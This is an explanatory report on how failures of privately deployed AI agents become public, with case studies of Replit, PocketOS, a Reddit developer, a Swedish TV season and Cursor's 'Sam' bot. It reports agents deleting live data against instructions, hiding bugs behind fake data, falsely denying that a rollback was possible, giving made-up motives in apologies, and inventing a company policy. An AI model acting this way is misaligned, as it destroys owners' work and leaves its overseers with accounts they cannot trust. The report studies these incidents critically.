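# How failures of privately deployed AI agents became public

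## What has to happen before a private failure becomes public

An AI agent is an AI system that acts or answers on someone's behalf. Some agents run commands on a company's servers, change files or spend money, while others only reply to customers in a chat window. Companies and individuals give them a great deal of routine work, much of it where no outsider can watch. A few failures in these private settings have still become widely known. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025, a support bot at the code editor Cursor invented a company policy the same year, and wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot led to a published ruling in 2024. Many more failures presumably stayed private. A failure becomes public only after a series of steps, any of which may not happen.

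### Agents, operators and private failures

Researchers define "agent" differently. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the word for systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat being an agent as a matter of degree, measured by how much work a system completes between points of human involvement. They classified 453 of 695 documented incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, and the other 242 as high autonomy. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has a stricter definition. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), reserve the label for systems that demonstrably carried out consequential work in several steps, regardless of how they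 were marketed.

The wide sense of "agent" works better for studying how failures come to light, because a chatbot that only answers questions can fail just as invisibly as an agent that deletes files. The cases therefore range from simple chatbots to agents that run commands. The Air Canada ruling does not establish whether a language model or a script of fixed replies produced the chatbot's answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia noted that the airline had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal relied on a general description of chatbots as automated systems.

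Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to handle appointments by text message. A patient asks to move a check-up from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent cancels Tuesday, never books Thursday, and replies that the change has gone through. On Thursday the patient turns up and has no appointment. The practice is the operator, the party that runs the agent for its own purposes (the AI Incident Database calls this party the deployer). The software company that makes the agent is the developer.

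A failure here means that an agent did something nobody had asked for, or gave a false answer, and someone was worse off or nearly so. The lost appointment is one example. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, but they found no consensus among experts on a definition as of July 2025.

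Weaknesses that researchers demonstrate in tests should be counted separately from failures in actual use, because mixing the two distorts any count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records and marked harm as realised only where a real party suffered a consequence, which was true of 184. Of the 285 records that began as a researcher's demonstration or a vulnerability reported to a vendor, only five met that standard. The team's employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses, but the distinction is sound.

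Private deployment means use inside an organisation, on a person's own systems or in one-to-one conversations, where outsiders cannot routinely observe what happens. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) covers a narrower case, the use of an AI system solely within the company that developed it, but its reasoning also applies here. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from sources such as user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and the scrutiny of competitors. When a system stays inside a company, they learn only what the company decides to disclose.

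A chatbot's failures can stay private even when it runs on a public website, because each customer sees only their own conversation. If a dental practice's chatbot loses a patient's appointment, the patient can't tell whether it lost five other people's appointments that week. The practice could find out, if somebody there thought to check. Outsiders can also test the chatbot themselves, which they can't do with an agent on a company's own servers.

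### Six stages, and what stops at each

Public incident databases catalogue AI failures, drawing mostly on news reports and other published sources. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a failure must pass through to appear in one: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture by a database, and falling within that database's scope. The list is based on reasoning, and the paper does not estimate what share of failures is lost at each stage. The first four filters largely determine whether a failure becomes public, while the last two determine whether someone searching the databases will find it.

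**Detection.** Someone has to notice the failure. If the dental patient had forgotten about Thursday too, nobody would have known that the check-up was cancelled. In an office, an undetected failure might be a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that everybody goes on using. In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Of these, 114 occurred at low autonomy, typically in finished work that looked just like correct work. All 152 were in the databases because they eventually surfaced, so the figure doesn't show how many failures never did.

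**Attribution.** Someone must notice the harm and also recognise that an AI system caused it. The receptionist may assume that the patient mixed up the days or that a colleague made a mistake. An engineer who finds records missing may blame a faulty script. Customers may believe that an employee wrote the AI's reply, in which case they will complain about a careless employee. Wang and colleagues counted 88 incidents in which people did not realise that they were talking to an AI or misunderstood its role.

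Even after a failure becomes public, it may remain unclear whether the AI caused it. Kumar and colleagues flagged the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. People also sometimes blame an AI system that was present but did not cause the harm. To guard against this, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

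**Recording.** A record of the failure has to exist and survive. The patient has the text messages, but the practice or the developer holds the log of what the agent did in the booking system, and that log may be erased in the next routine deletion. Without a surviving record, the person who describes the failure cannot prove it. Ezell and colleagues argue that to work out why an agent failed, investigators need its activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Public databases seldom have this material because they depend on what people volunteer, which usually leaves out sensitive items such as the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting.

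Published accounts can lack detail for the same reason. In 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the source does not establish whether any safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues also set aside 52 further leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

**Disclosure and reporting.** The record must then reach someone who will report it. At the dental practice, the failure most likely stays private, because the manager reads the log, apologises, changes a setting and has no reason to tell anyone else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the shortage of public reports to concern for reputation, and notes that no one collects the subtler failures that organisations regularly discover in their own use of agents. The few legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and neither the EU's rules nor California's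 require the authorities to publish the reports they receive, so a failure reported to an authority may still not become public.

These stages can happen out of order. A customer can post a complaint before anyone has worked out that a bot wrote the answer, and the attribution then happens in public.

**Capture.** A failure can be public and still missing from every database, for instance when the only account of it is a thread on a users' forum. How likely this is depends on how the databases collect reports, and the two best-known ones use quite different methods.

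Contributors send articles, court filings and posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what each one documents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions behind 1,460 incidents. Only 123 named contributors made 4,932 of those submissions. Most of the contributors who described their methods send in what they come across in their reading. The editors prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing or a company's own disclosure, followed by independent reporting. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. This matters for private failures because the person posting is often the only witness.

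The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. The monitor gathers articles on an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to show up as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. That is far more than the AI Incident Database holds, but some of the difference comes from duplicates and from trend pieces that describe no single event. For now, a failure that no news outlet covers cannot enter the monitor, though the OECD is preparing to take open submissions and hopes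 to add court rulings.

Even published failures are recorded inconsistently. Wang and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title in the AI Incident Database and a similar public catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository. One had 16 and the other 20, and only six incidents appeared in both. The sample is small and the two catalogues differ in what they accept, but anyone who searched only one would have missed many of the incidents.

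**Scope.** Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition. The dental patient's wasted trip almost certainly would not, because Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary customer inconvenience. They also exclude routine outages and errors that never leave testing or a private draft. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on, they usually class it as a product error or an "issue", their term for a hazard that has not yet led to a harmful event.

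Under the guide's rule, an event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If an agent tries to delete a company's records and a built-in safeguard blocks the command, by default the attempt is usually not even a near miss, although other operators of the same agent would want to hear about it.

### Which failures get through

Mengesha and colleagues name several biases that operate across these stages: visibility, detection, the incentive to disclose, appeal to the media, geography and language, and the victim's ability to be heard. In their account the biases multiply, so a failure that is a little hard to see, a little embarrassing and reported only in Portuguese is much less likely to become public than any one of those factors would suggest.

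The incidents most likely to reach a database are acute, dramatic, novel and clearly caused by an AI system. They harm individual consumers who speak English, have resources and are vocal, especially in a regulated sector or a fashionable field. One of the paper's examples is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Incidents that people could detect and record but had trouble attributing or disclosing fall in the middle, such as cases of algorithmic bias that come out through litigation. The least likely are slow, subtle and diffuse harms to marginalised or remote people, where someone has a reason to keep quiet and no institution keeps a record. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, until its owner replaces it without anyone having identified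 the pattern.

Atherton and McGregor describe much the same bias in their own database, and add that it may under-represent harms inside private organisations. McGregor is an author of both works, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues separately warn that the public record may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear in it. None of them could measure the bias directly, because nobody can sample incidents that left no public trace. Their view is a plausible judgement by people who know the databases well.

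Sudden failures of privately deployed agents are likely to become public more often than gradual ones. If an agent wipes a company's live database, the damage happens at once and the owner can describe it in a sentence. Miscoding one invoice in fifty for a year may cost as much, but the errors are spread over time, and the firm that finds them has little to gain by announcing them.

### Who can speak first

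The first discloser is the person or body whose statement first makes a failure known outside the parties involved. There are six main candidates, and they differ in what they can see and what they risk by speaking:

- The user, who was there when the agent failed and often has the transcript. A user who is also the operator, such as a founder working with a coding agent, needs nobody's permission to talk about the loss.
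- A group of customers. Each has seen one conversation, but by comparing notes they can discover that a strange answer was no isolated slip.
- A court or tribunal that publishes its decision, whether or not the company wanted the attention.
- A journalist who tests a system that is open to the public, or an insider who passes on records from one that is not.
- An affected outsider who never used the agent and may not have known that it existed. Wang and colleagues found harm of this kind among the high-autonomy incidents.
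- The operator or developer itself, which usually has the best records and the most to lose.

Incident databases are a poor guide to which of these parties disclosed a failure first. The core fields in the AI Incident Database cover the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but not the discloser. Its editors base each entry on the best accessible report, which may not be the earliest. The Agent Incident Registry does code how an event surfaced, but its four classes (attacks, failures without an attacker, vulnerability reports and research demonstrations) don't identify who made the first statement. Finding that out requires comparing the dates of the original posts, filings and articles.

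## Tracing a failure to its first discloser: Replit and other losses reported by their owners

The first discloser is easiest to identify when the owner of the lost data announced the failure. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, did this in July 2025, when he posted on X that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database. He and Replit's chief executive both commented publicly within days, so his case is a good one for learning how to trace a disclosure.

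### Six questions, in order

Start with whichever article or database entry is at hand and follow its attributions ("according to", "in a post on X") back until they run out. Then ask:

1. Who noticed first? It may be a user who opens an empty application, a customer, or an engineer reading a log. Sometimes the first warning is in the agent's own output. The person who noticed is often not the person who spoke.
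2. Who told outsiders first, and when? Look for the earliest dated statement that someone outside the parties could read. A message to the vendor's support desk does not count, but a public post that tags the vendor does. Take the date from the post itself and allow for time zones.
3. What evidence did they hold? A log that a machine wrote during the event is better than a screenshot of a chat, and a screenshot is better than memory. Ask too what the speaker was in no position to see.
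4. What bound them to silence? Employees have contracts, and business customers may have signed confidentiality clauses. An owner often has neither problem.
5. What did they gain or risk by speaking? People speak up because they want their data back, a refund or attention, and they risk ridicule, lost customers or a lawsuit. A motive does not make a claim false, but it shows where corroboration is needed. A statement that hurts the speaker deserves extra weight.
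6. Who repeated the story, and what did anyone later correct? Compare each retelling with the first statement and mark the details that have no source. Then look for later statements by everyone involved, including the first discloser, because early accounts are often wrong about whether a loss is permanent.

Motive comes late in the list because people are tempted to start with it, and someone who has already decided that the owner wanted attention may never check whether the database was really empty.

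### Replit, July 2025

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts his experience using his own posts. On 12 July he blogged that he had built a prototype in a few hours. Some days later he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used" and reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

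Lemkin then began complaining that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. In another post he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. On 18 July he wrote, in a post reproduced by The Stack, that Replit had gone "rogue during a code freeze and shutdown" and deleted everything. A code freeze is a temporary order not to change the software. Lemkin had given that order to the agent in the chat, and Replit had no mechanism to enforce it.

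So Lemkin was the first to notice the failure and the first to disclose it, and he started posting before he was sure what had happened. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the start of the trouble to 17 July, while The Register dates it to 18 July. Their counts of the days of the trial also differ by one, so time zones probably explain the gap.

Lemkin's evidence was a set of screenshots of the conversation. SaaStr's account puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, but does not explain who counted them. It also switches between "our" database and "his", as though parts of it came from press coverage, so the dated posts are the better source where the two differ. The Stack pointed out a larger gap, which is that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot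 check what he had told the agent before the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July and confirmed the central fact. Fortune quotes his post: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." He called this unacceptable. A company has little reason to admit this if its own records show otherwise, so his statement is stronger evidence than the screenshots. It does not confirm the number of records or the wording of Lemkin's instructions.

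The loss was temporary. Lemkin had asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and the agent told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. Judging by the dates of his posts, he was without his data for about a day. TechTarget reports that Masad attributed the agent's wrong answer to a lack of access to the right internal documents. The Stack was more critical of Lemkin, because Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature as covering database changes.

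Nothing seems to have bound Lemkin to silence. He subscribed to the product as an ordinary customer and headed the company that owned the data, so he was both user and operator. A SaaStr employee with the same screenshots would have had to ask him before publishing them. Lemkin stood to gain attention from an audience that cares about this kind of product, and The Stack listed "trolling for engagement" among the possible explanations. He also risked looking foolish, and The Stack asked in the same article whether he was gullible. Masad's confirmation settles that the deletion happened, whatever Lemkin's motives were.

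#### Why this one came out

The case became public partly because Lemkin had an audience, was already writing about the trial, kept screenshots and needed nobody's permission.

Without the audience, the post might have ended up like *Claude deleted my one week work!*, in which Saw_Moe reported on a Google developer forum that an agent had deleted the source code of a web application, and included the agent's written admission. A reply apologised, promised an investigation and recommended filing a bug report. That post is also public, but few people look through support threads.

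Lemkin's running diary may have mattered just as much. He was posting every day, so he reported the deletion as part of that routine, before he knew that the data could be recovered. An owner who waited until the next day would have had a working database again and much less reason to say anything. If the agent had correctly told Lemkin to use the rollback, the deletion might have led to only one irritable post among many.

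Screenshots made the story easy to believe and reprint, although Masad's reply would have confirmed the deletion without them. Permission was probably the only condition essential to the case becoming public.

#### What the retellings changed

According to The Register, Lemkin said in a video that the agent had, among other errors, created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs instead says the agent tried to hide the deletion by inventing about 4,000 user accounts. The newsletter's version makes a better story because it connects two separate complaints.

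Accounts also differ on what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. The Register quotes him on them directly after mentioning the fictional people. SaaStr's account links them to code changes during the freeze, and in the newsletter they are eleven orders not to touch the live database. An article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with recovering the data, whereas Lemkin's post describes a rollback that worked although the agent had ruled it out. The newsletter also says Lemkin vowed never to trust the tool again, but according to SFist (2025), he was still using it in late July, after what he called "mega improvements".

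The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of The Register's article, so readers of the database can get to the original posts in one step.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

The most quoted part of the Replit case is the text the agent generated when Lemkin demanded an explanation for the deletion. It described "a catastrophic error of judgement" and a violation of his trust and instructions. According to Fortune, the agent's answers also included an admission of "panicking in response to empty queries" and the line "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

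This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model answers by continuing the conversation, which normally includes the commands the agent has run and their results. A statement about which command it ran may therefore accurately reflect that record. But unless the agent wrote out its reasoning before it acted, the transcript contains no motive, and the model supplies one that fits the situation. Here an angry owner was asking why, and an apology with a human-sounding reason fits that very well. Torsten Volk, an analyst TechTarget interviewed, said more bluntly that the model "just predicts what 'sounds right'".

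The Replit conversation itself gives two reasons to doubt the agent's account. The agent was wrong about the rollback, a claim Lemkin could test. It also referred to "months of work" on a project that was nine days old. Some of the contact data may have been older, but the phrase reads more like part of an apology than an accurate description.

Sorting the main claims by what they rest on gives this picture:

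| Claim | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin's posts and Masad's confirmation | Strong |
| Testing and live use shared one database | The company's own account and Masad's promise to separate them | Strong |
| Lemkin had ordered a code freeze | His posts and screenshots, without the full prompts | Fairly strong |
| The loss came to 1,206 executive and 1,196 company records | The company's own account, with no method given | Plausible |
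| The agent acted because it "panicked" | The agent's text alone | Weak |
| A rollback was impossible | The agent's text alone | False |

Retellings tend to omit these distinctions. SaaStr's account lists the "panic" as part of the explanation for the deletion, although the only evidence for it is the agent's own text. Lemkin became more careful, telling Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database and found out that they were wrong.

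An agent's confession is still useful as a lead. It may name a command, file or rule that an investigator can look for in records the agent did not write. A confession also helps a failure become public because journalists like to quote it. Fortune put the Replit agent's apology in its headline.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy meant for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It then took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's production database at Railway, the company that hosts its data.

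Most people learned of this from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted a long statement on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on Saturday 25 April. The post had more than 6.8 million views by the time ABC News reported on it (Leib 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In the statement, Crane says he had already notified Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "publicly on X" within ten minutes of the deletion. If so, the first disclosure was a call for help on Friday, the day before the statement.

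Crane had the text of the command that deleted the volume, the agent's explanation and Railway's published documentation. Railway had its own record of the request. Its post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, reprinted the command and confirmed that the request was authenticated, meaning it carried a valid credential.

As the owner, Crane could speak freely, and he had pressing reasons to. He wanted his data back, and his customers already knew something was wrong, because people were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. He also invited reporters to contact him and mentioned that he had consulted lawyers. In those circumstances, he naturally put the vendors' faults first. His statement presents the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and says much less about PocketOS's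 own choices.

Crane's account also overstated the loss. He wrote that the backups had gone with the volume and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. On the Sunday, he announced that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper's stepping in. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface. Crane had honestly reported what he could see, but he could not see Railway's off-site storage.

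#### How the agent got the credential

Accounts of the PocketOS incident differ most on how the agent got a credential that could delete production data. According to Crane, PocketOS had created an API token, a kind of password for programs, to add and remove web domains, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete volumes, and that they would not have stored it if they had.

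Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Freedom of the Press Foundation went further, writing that the developer gave the model access to the production environment, where it deleted "production code" along with the backups. The story had grown again by October, when *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) mentioned, while covering another incident, an agent that had wiped out a person's entire company by deleting the code it ran on. Crane's statement is about a database, not code, and PocketOS was still in business. Even Leib's generally careful report describes Cursor as Railway's product, though they are separate companies.

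Who is to blame depends partly on whether the agent "found" the token or was "granted" it. Railway could tell that the token was valid and how much it allowed, but only PocketOS could know how the agent got it, so the founder's statement is the better source on this point. According to a Plushcap summary of Railway's blog post, the token was stored locally and covered the whole account, which is compatible with the founder's statement.

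Crane's version still calls for some caution. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised taking the details "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot. Crane treated the agent's explanation as testimony, "on the record, in writing". The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, which can be checked, and Crane wrote that it matched Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. But no log could confirm the agent's statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

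### The 48,000 deleted files, September 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. By the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the story on 25 September, the post had disappeared. The developer was the first to disclose the failure publicly, but the first notice of it came from the agent, in a message that told "Craig" to stop and read, then said "I broke something." Such a message is valuable as an alert because the owner can check the folder immediately without having to trust the agent's explanation.

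*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them and deleted the contents of the real project. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believed the other 48,218 were live files. The deletion also damaged the local Git history, which stored earlier versions that the developer might have used to restore the project.

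A log and a known quirk of Windows links explain the failure much better than an apology does. But outsiders have only the developer's description of the log, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) suggests that the post disappeared because it included a photograph of a screen. The post had drawn more than 1,400 replies in five days. Anyone tracing the case now has to rely on articles that quote it, which is a good reason to save a copy of a first disclosure on the day it appears.

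The coverage identifies the developer only by occupation and gives no sign of a following like Lemkin's. The developer found readers on a Reddit forum devoted to Claude, and the agent's strange message gave them something to share. An owner evidently doesn't need a personal audience if the story is striking enough and the forum is busy.

### The Swedish television season, October 2026

A fourth, similar story came from unnamed sources. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, about a month before its premiere. Örn (2026) relayed the report that morning in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, writing that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown", and its press officer did not know of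 any AI involvement.

The owner did not report this loss as an AI failure. The first disclosers were anonymous sources who spoke to *Aftonbladet*, so outsiders cannot judge what they had seen or what they risked. TV4 then investigated. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* a backup had failed, and that the investigation attributed the deletion to human error, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, and the editors had to edit the season again.

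The claim that an AI agent deleted the season spread anyway. Some outlets were careful from the start: Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026) led with the technical breakdown, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed on the first day. But on 15 October Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* kept the agent in the headline and reported TV4's contrary finding further down. Prada's article for Vice put human error in the subheading but presented the AI agent as fact in the text. A day later, Utley (2026) still had AI in the headline, *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*.

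Prada opened with the PocketOS deletion and continued, "Well, it happened again". Reporters and readers had learned from earlier cases what an agent deletion looks like, and this one fitted the pattern. That familiarity makes a false attribution easier to believe.

TV4 has a reputation to protect, but human error and a failed backup also reflect badly on it. A named official's account of an investigation outweighs an anonymous claim that nobody has since supported. On present evidence, the case does not belong in a count of agent failures. It would count again if someone produced a server log showing an agent at work.

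### Whether the owners were to blame

Many readers of these stories concluded that the owners alone were to blame. The Stack asked why anybody would let such a tool near a live system without a separate test environment. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticised PocketOS for keeping the token in its code. According to a bot-written summary of the Reddit thread about the 48,000 files, the developer had ignored basic practice. In December 2025, a commenter on *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a post shared by tamnd, made the same argument, pointing to a setting that stops the agent from asking permission before it runs a command.

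This argument has some merit. Crane's company did leave a powerful token where an agent could find it, and the developer on Reddit admitted to having no current copy of the project in a remote repository. In each case, the missing precaution would have prevented most of the damage.

But the owners often did not know what access they were giving. Replit's customers used a single database for testing and live use, and SaaStr, considering whether the loss was its own fault, wrote that nobody there had imagined such an arrangement. Masad wrote that the deletion should never have been possible, and he did not blame the customer. Railway made a similar concession. Tom's Hardware reported that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but that deletions made through the API took effect at once. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*,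 a forum thread started by sungkhum, Railway users faulted PocketOS for the stray key but also asked for keys with narrower permissions. As for the 48,000 files, Antipov notes that Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but that the built-in version does not work on Windows without an additional Linux layer.

Careless access explains why an agent was able to do so much damage, but not why it deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, so it doesn't settle attribution. Atherton and McGregor's test, whether the harm would have happened anyway, separates the cases well. Without an agent, Lemkin's database, Crane's volume and the Reddit developer's files would probably all have survived, while the Swedish season, if TV4 is right, would still have been lost.

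Blame affects who is willing to speak. Lemkin and Crane ran their own companies and could put up with some mockery. Crane told ABC News a few days later that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. An employee who had left the same token in the same file would have found it harder to explain the mistake to an employer, and harder still to explain it to 6.8 million people.

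## When customers compare answers: Cursor's support bot

Unlike Lemkin, Crane and the developer who lost 48,000 files, customers of the code editor Cursor didn't know an AI was involved when they made its failure public in April 2025. The failure came from a customer support bot, not from Cursor's coding agent. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had the bot answering emails under the name "Sam".

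### The order of events

In mid-April, developers who used Cursor on more than one computer found that switching machines logged them out. One of them wrote to support, and Sam, the support bot, replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". The trade publication eWeek took that wording from the developer's Reddit post. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* gives the developer's Reddit username as BrokenToasterOven. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes another phrase from Sam's email, which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

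The complaint appeared on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Readers believed the policy was real. Some called it "asinine" and threatened to cancel, and others said they had cancelled.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then replied on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy." He wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised for the confusion and said the company was looking into a bug behind the logouts. He later traced the logouts to a security update.

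The exact times are hard to establish. Goldman's article appeared on Saturday 19 April and places the complaint "earlier this week". None of the press accounts gives the time between the complaint and the company's correction, and they disagree about whether the company was quick. Goldman wrote that Truell "finally" responded and CX Network that the company "eventually" clarified matters, while eWeek wrote that he stepped in "quickly". The Reddit post would settle the matter, but eWeek describes it as deleted and does not say who removed it. A customer would have had quite different reasons for removing it than a moderator.

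The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* dates the incident to 19 April, the day Goldman's article appeared and at least a day after the complaint. The entry is based on three press reports and does not list the customer's post or Truell's reply as separate reports.

Nobody has published a count of the cancellations or shown how many the false policy caused. On Cursor's forum, customers also talked about leaving because of the logouts, without mentioning Sam. Some would probably have left even if support had told them the truth about the bug.

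### What the customers compared

Accounts differ on how many people received the false answer. According to The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the bot told "several customers" about the change. Goldman also refers to customers in the plural. But eWeek describes a single user who contacted support, and *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) also begins with one customer's query. The phrases reporters quote could all come from one email.

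An invented rule looks more genuine when customers compare answers and find they all received the same one, but somebody will notice if the rules differ. Marcus Merrell of the testing firm Sauce Labs, quoted by eWeek, named "non-deterministic results" as one of the bot's two problems, meaning that the same question can produce different answers. In principle, customers could catch a bot by comparing its answers, but none of these accounts describes customers comparing contradictory emails from Sam.

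Cursor's customers mostly compared logouts rather than the support bot's answers. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, someone with two or three devices asked whether anybody else kept having to log in again, and several people said they did. One reply advised against using Cursor on several devices at once, and later posters treated this as a rule. "What's with this rule?" one customer asked. Another complained that Cursor hadn't mentioned the restriction when they bought it, and a third hoped the company would "reconsider this policy". In a separate thread, *Frequent Re-login Issues with Cursor Across Multiple Devices*, a customer concluded from the logouts alone that the login policy had "become stricter".

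Sam's explanation was therefore one that customers could also reach without any help from a bot. That made it easy to believe.

Some customers in the logout thread also found the real cause by comparing which versions of the program they were running. Logging in opened one session in version 0.48.7 but more than ten in 0.48.9, and the new sessions pushed out the old ones. One customer found that two Cursor windows on one computer could log each other out, which a device limit would not explain. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, another customer saw over ten active sessions appear after an ordinary login, and someone replied that going back to 0.48.7 had solved the problem. These reports fit Truell's explanation that an update was at fault.

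Customers could diagnose the bug by testing their own copies of the program, but they had no similar way to check a policy. A company can change its terms overnight, so even a customer who had read all of Cursor's website could not be sure that Sam was wrong.

### A false rule close to a real one

Sam's policy may have had some basis in fact, though most coverage describes it as pure invention. In the logout thread on Cursor's forum, someone evidently from the company wrote that it was true that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". The person added that the company wanted to support people who owned several machines, blamed the logouts on recent changes with "unintended side effects", and promised a fix within about 24 hours.

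Older threads contain similar advice. In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, the company allowed a second computer but mentioned a limit on how many devices could be logged in at once. According to a reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account*, two or three devices were allowed, but using them simultaneously "isn't currently working" and might lead to restrictions on the account.

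The advice continued after Truell's denial. In *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, v-machine asked about moving between two systems and was told that an account "should be used on one machine at a time". The answer in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* was that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out.

Customers could use several machines, but Cursor discouraged them from using two at once and sometimes enforced this. Sam described a stricter limit of one device per subscription. Truell was right that no such policy existed, but his reply, as quoted in the press, did not mention the narrower restriction or explain what material the bot had worked from. The bot may have garbled real guidance, or it may have made up a reason for the logouts that happened to resemble that guidance.

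Either way, a customer who tried to check Sam's answer on the forum could easily have come away thinking it was correct.

### Disclosure and attribution by different parties

BrokenToasterOven disclosed the email and complained about the policy it described. Truell then revealed that the email was an AI failure. Only Anysphere could confirm that the policy did not exist and that Sam was a bot. The Star also reports that customers complained first, and that some became angrier when they learned what had really happened.

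Naming a single first discloser is therefore slightly misleading. The customer comes closest, because without the customer's post Truell would have had nothing to answer in public. But from the post alone, the public would have learned about an unpopular rule and not about an AI failure.

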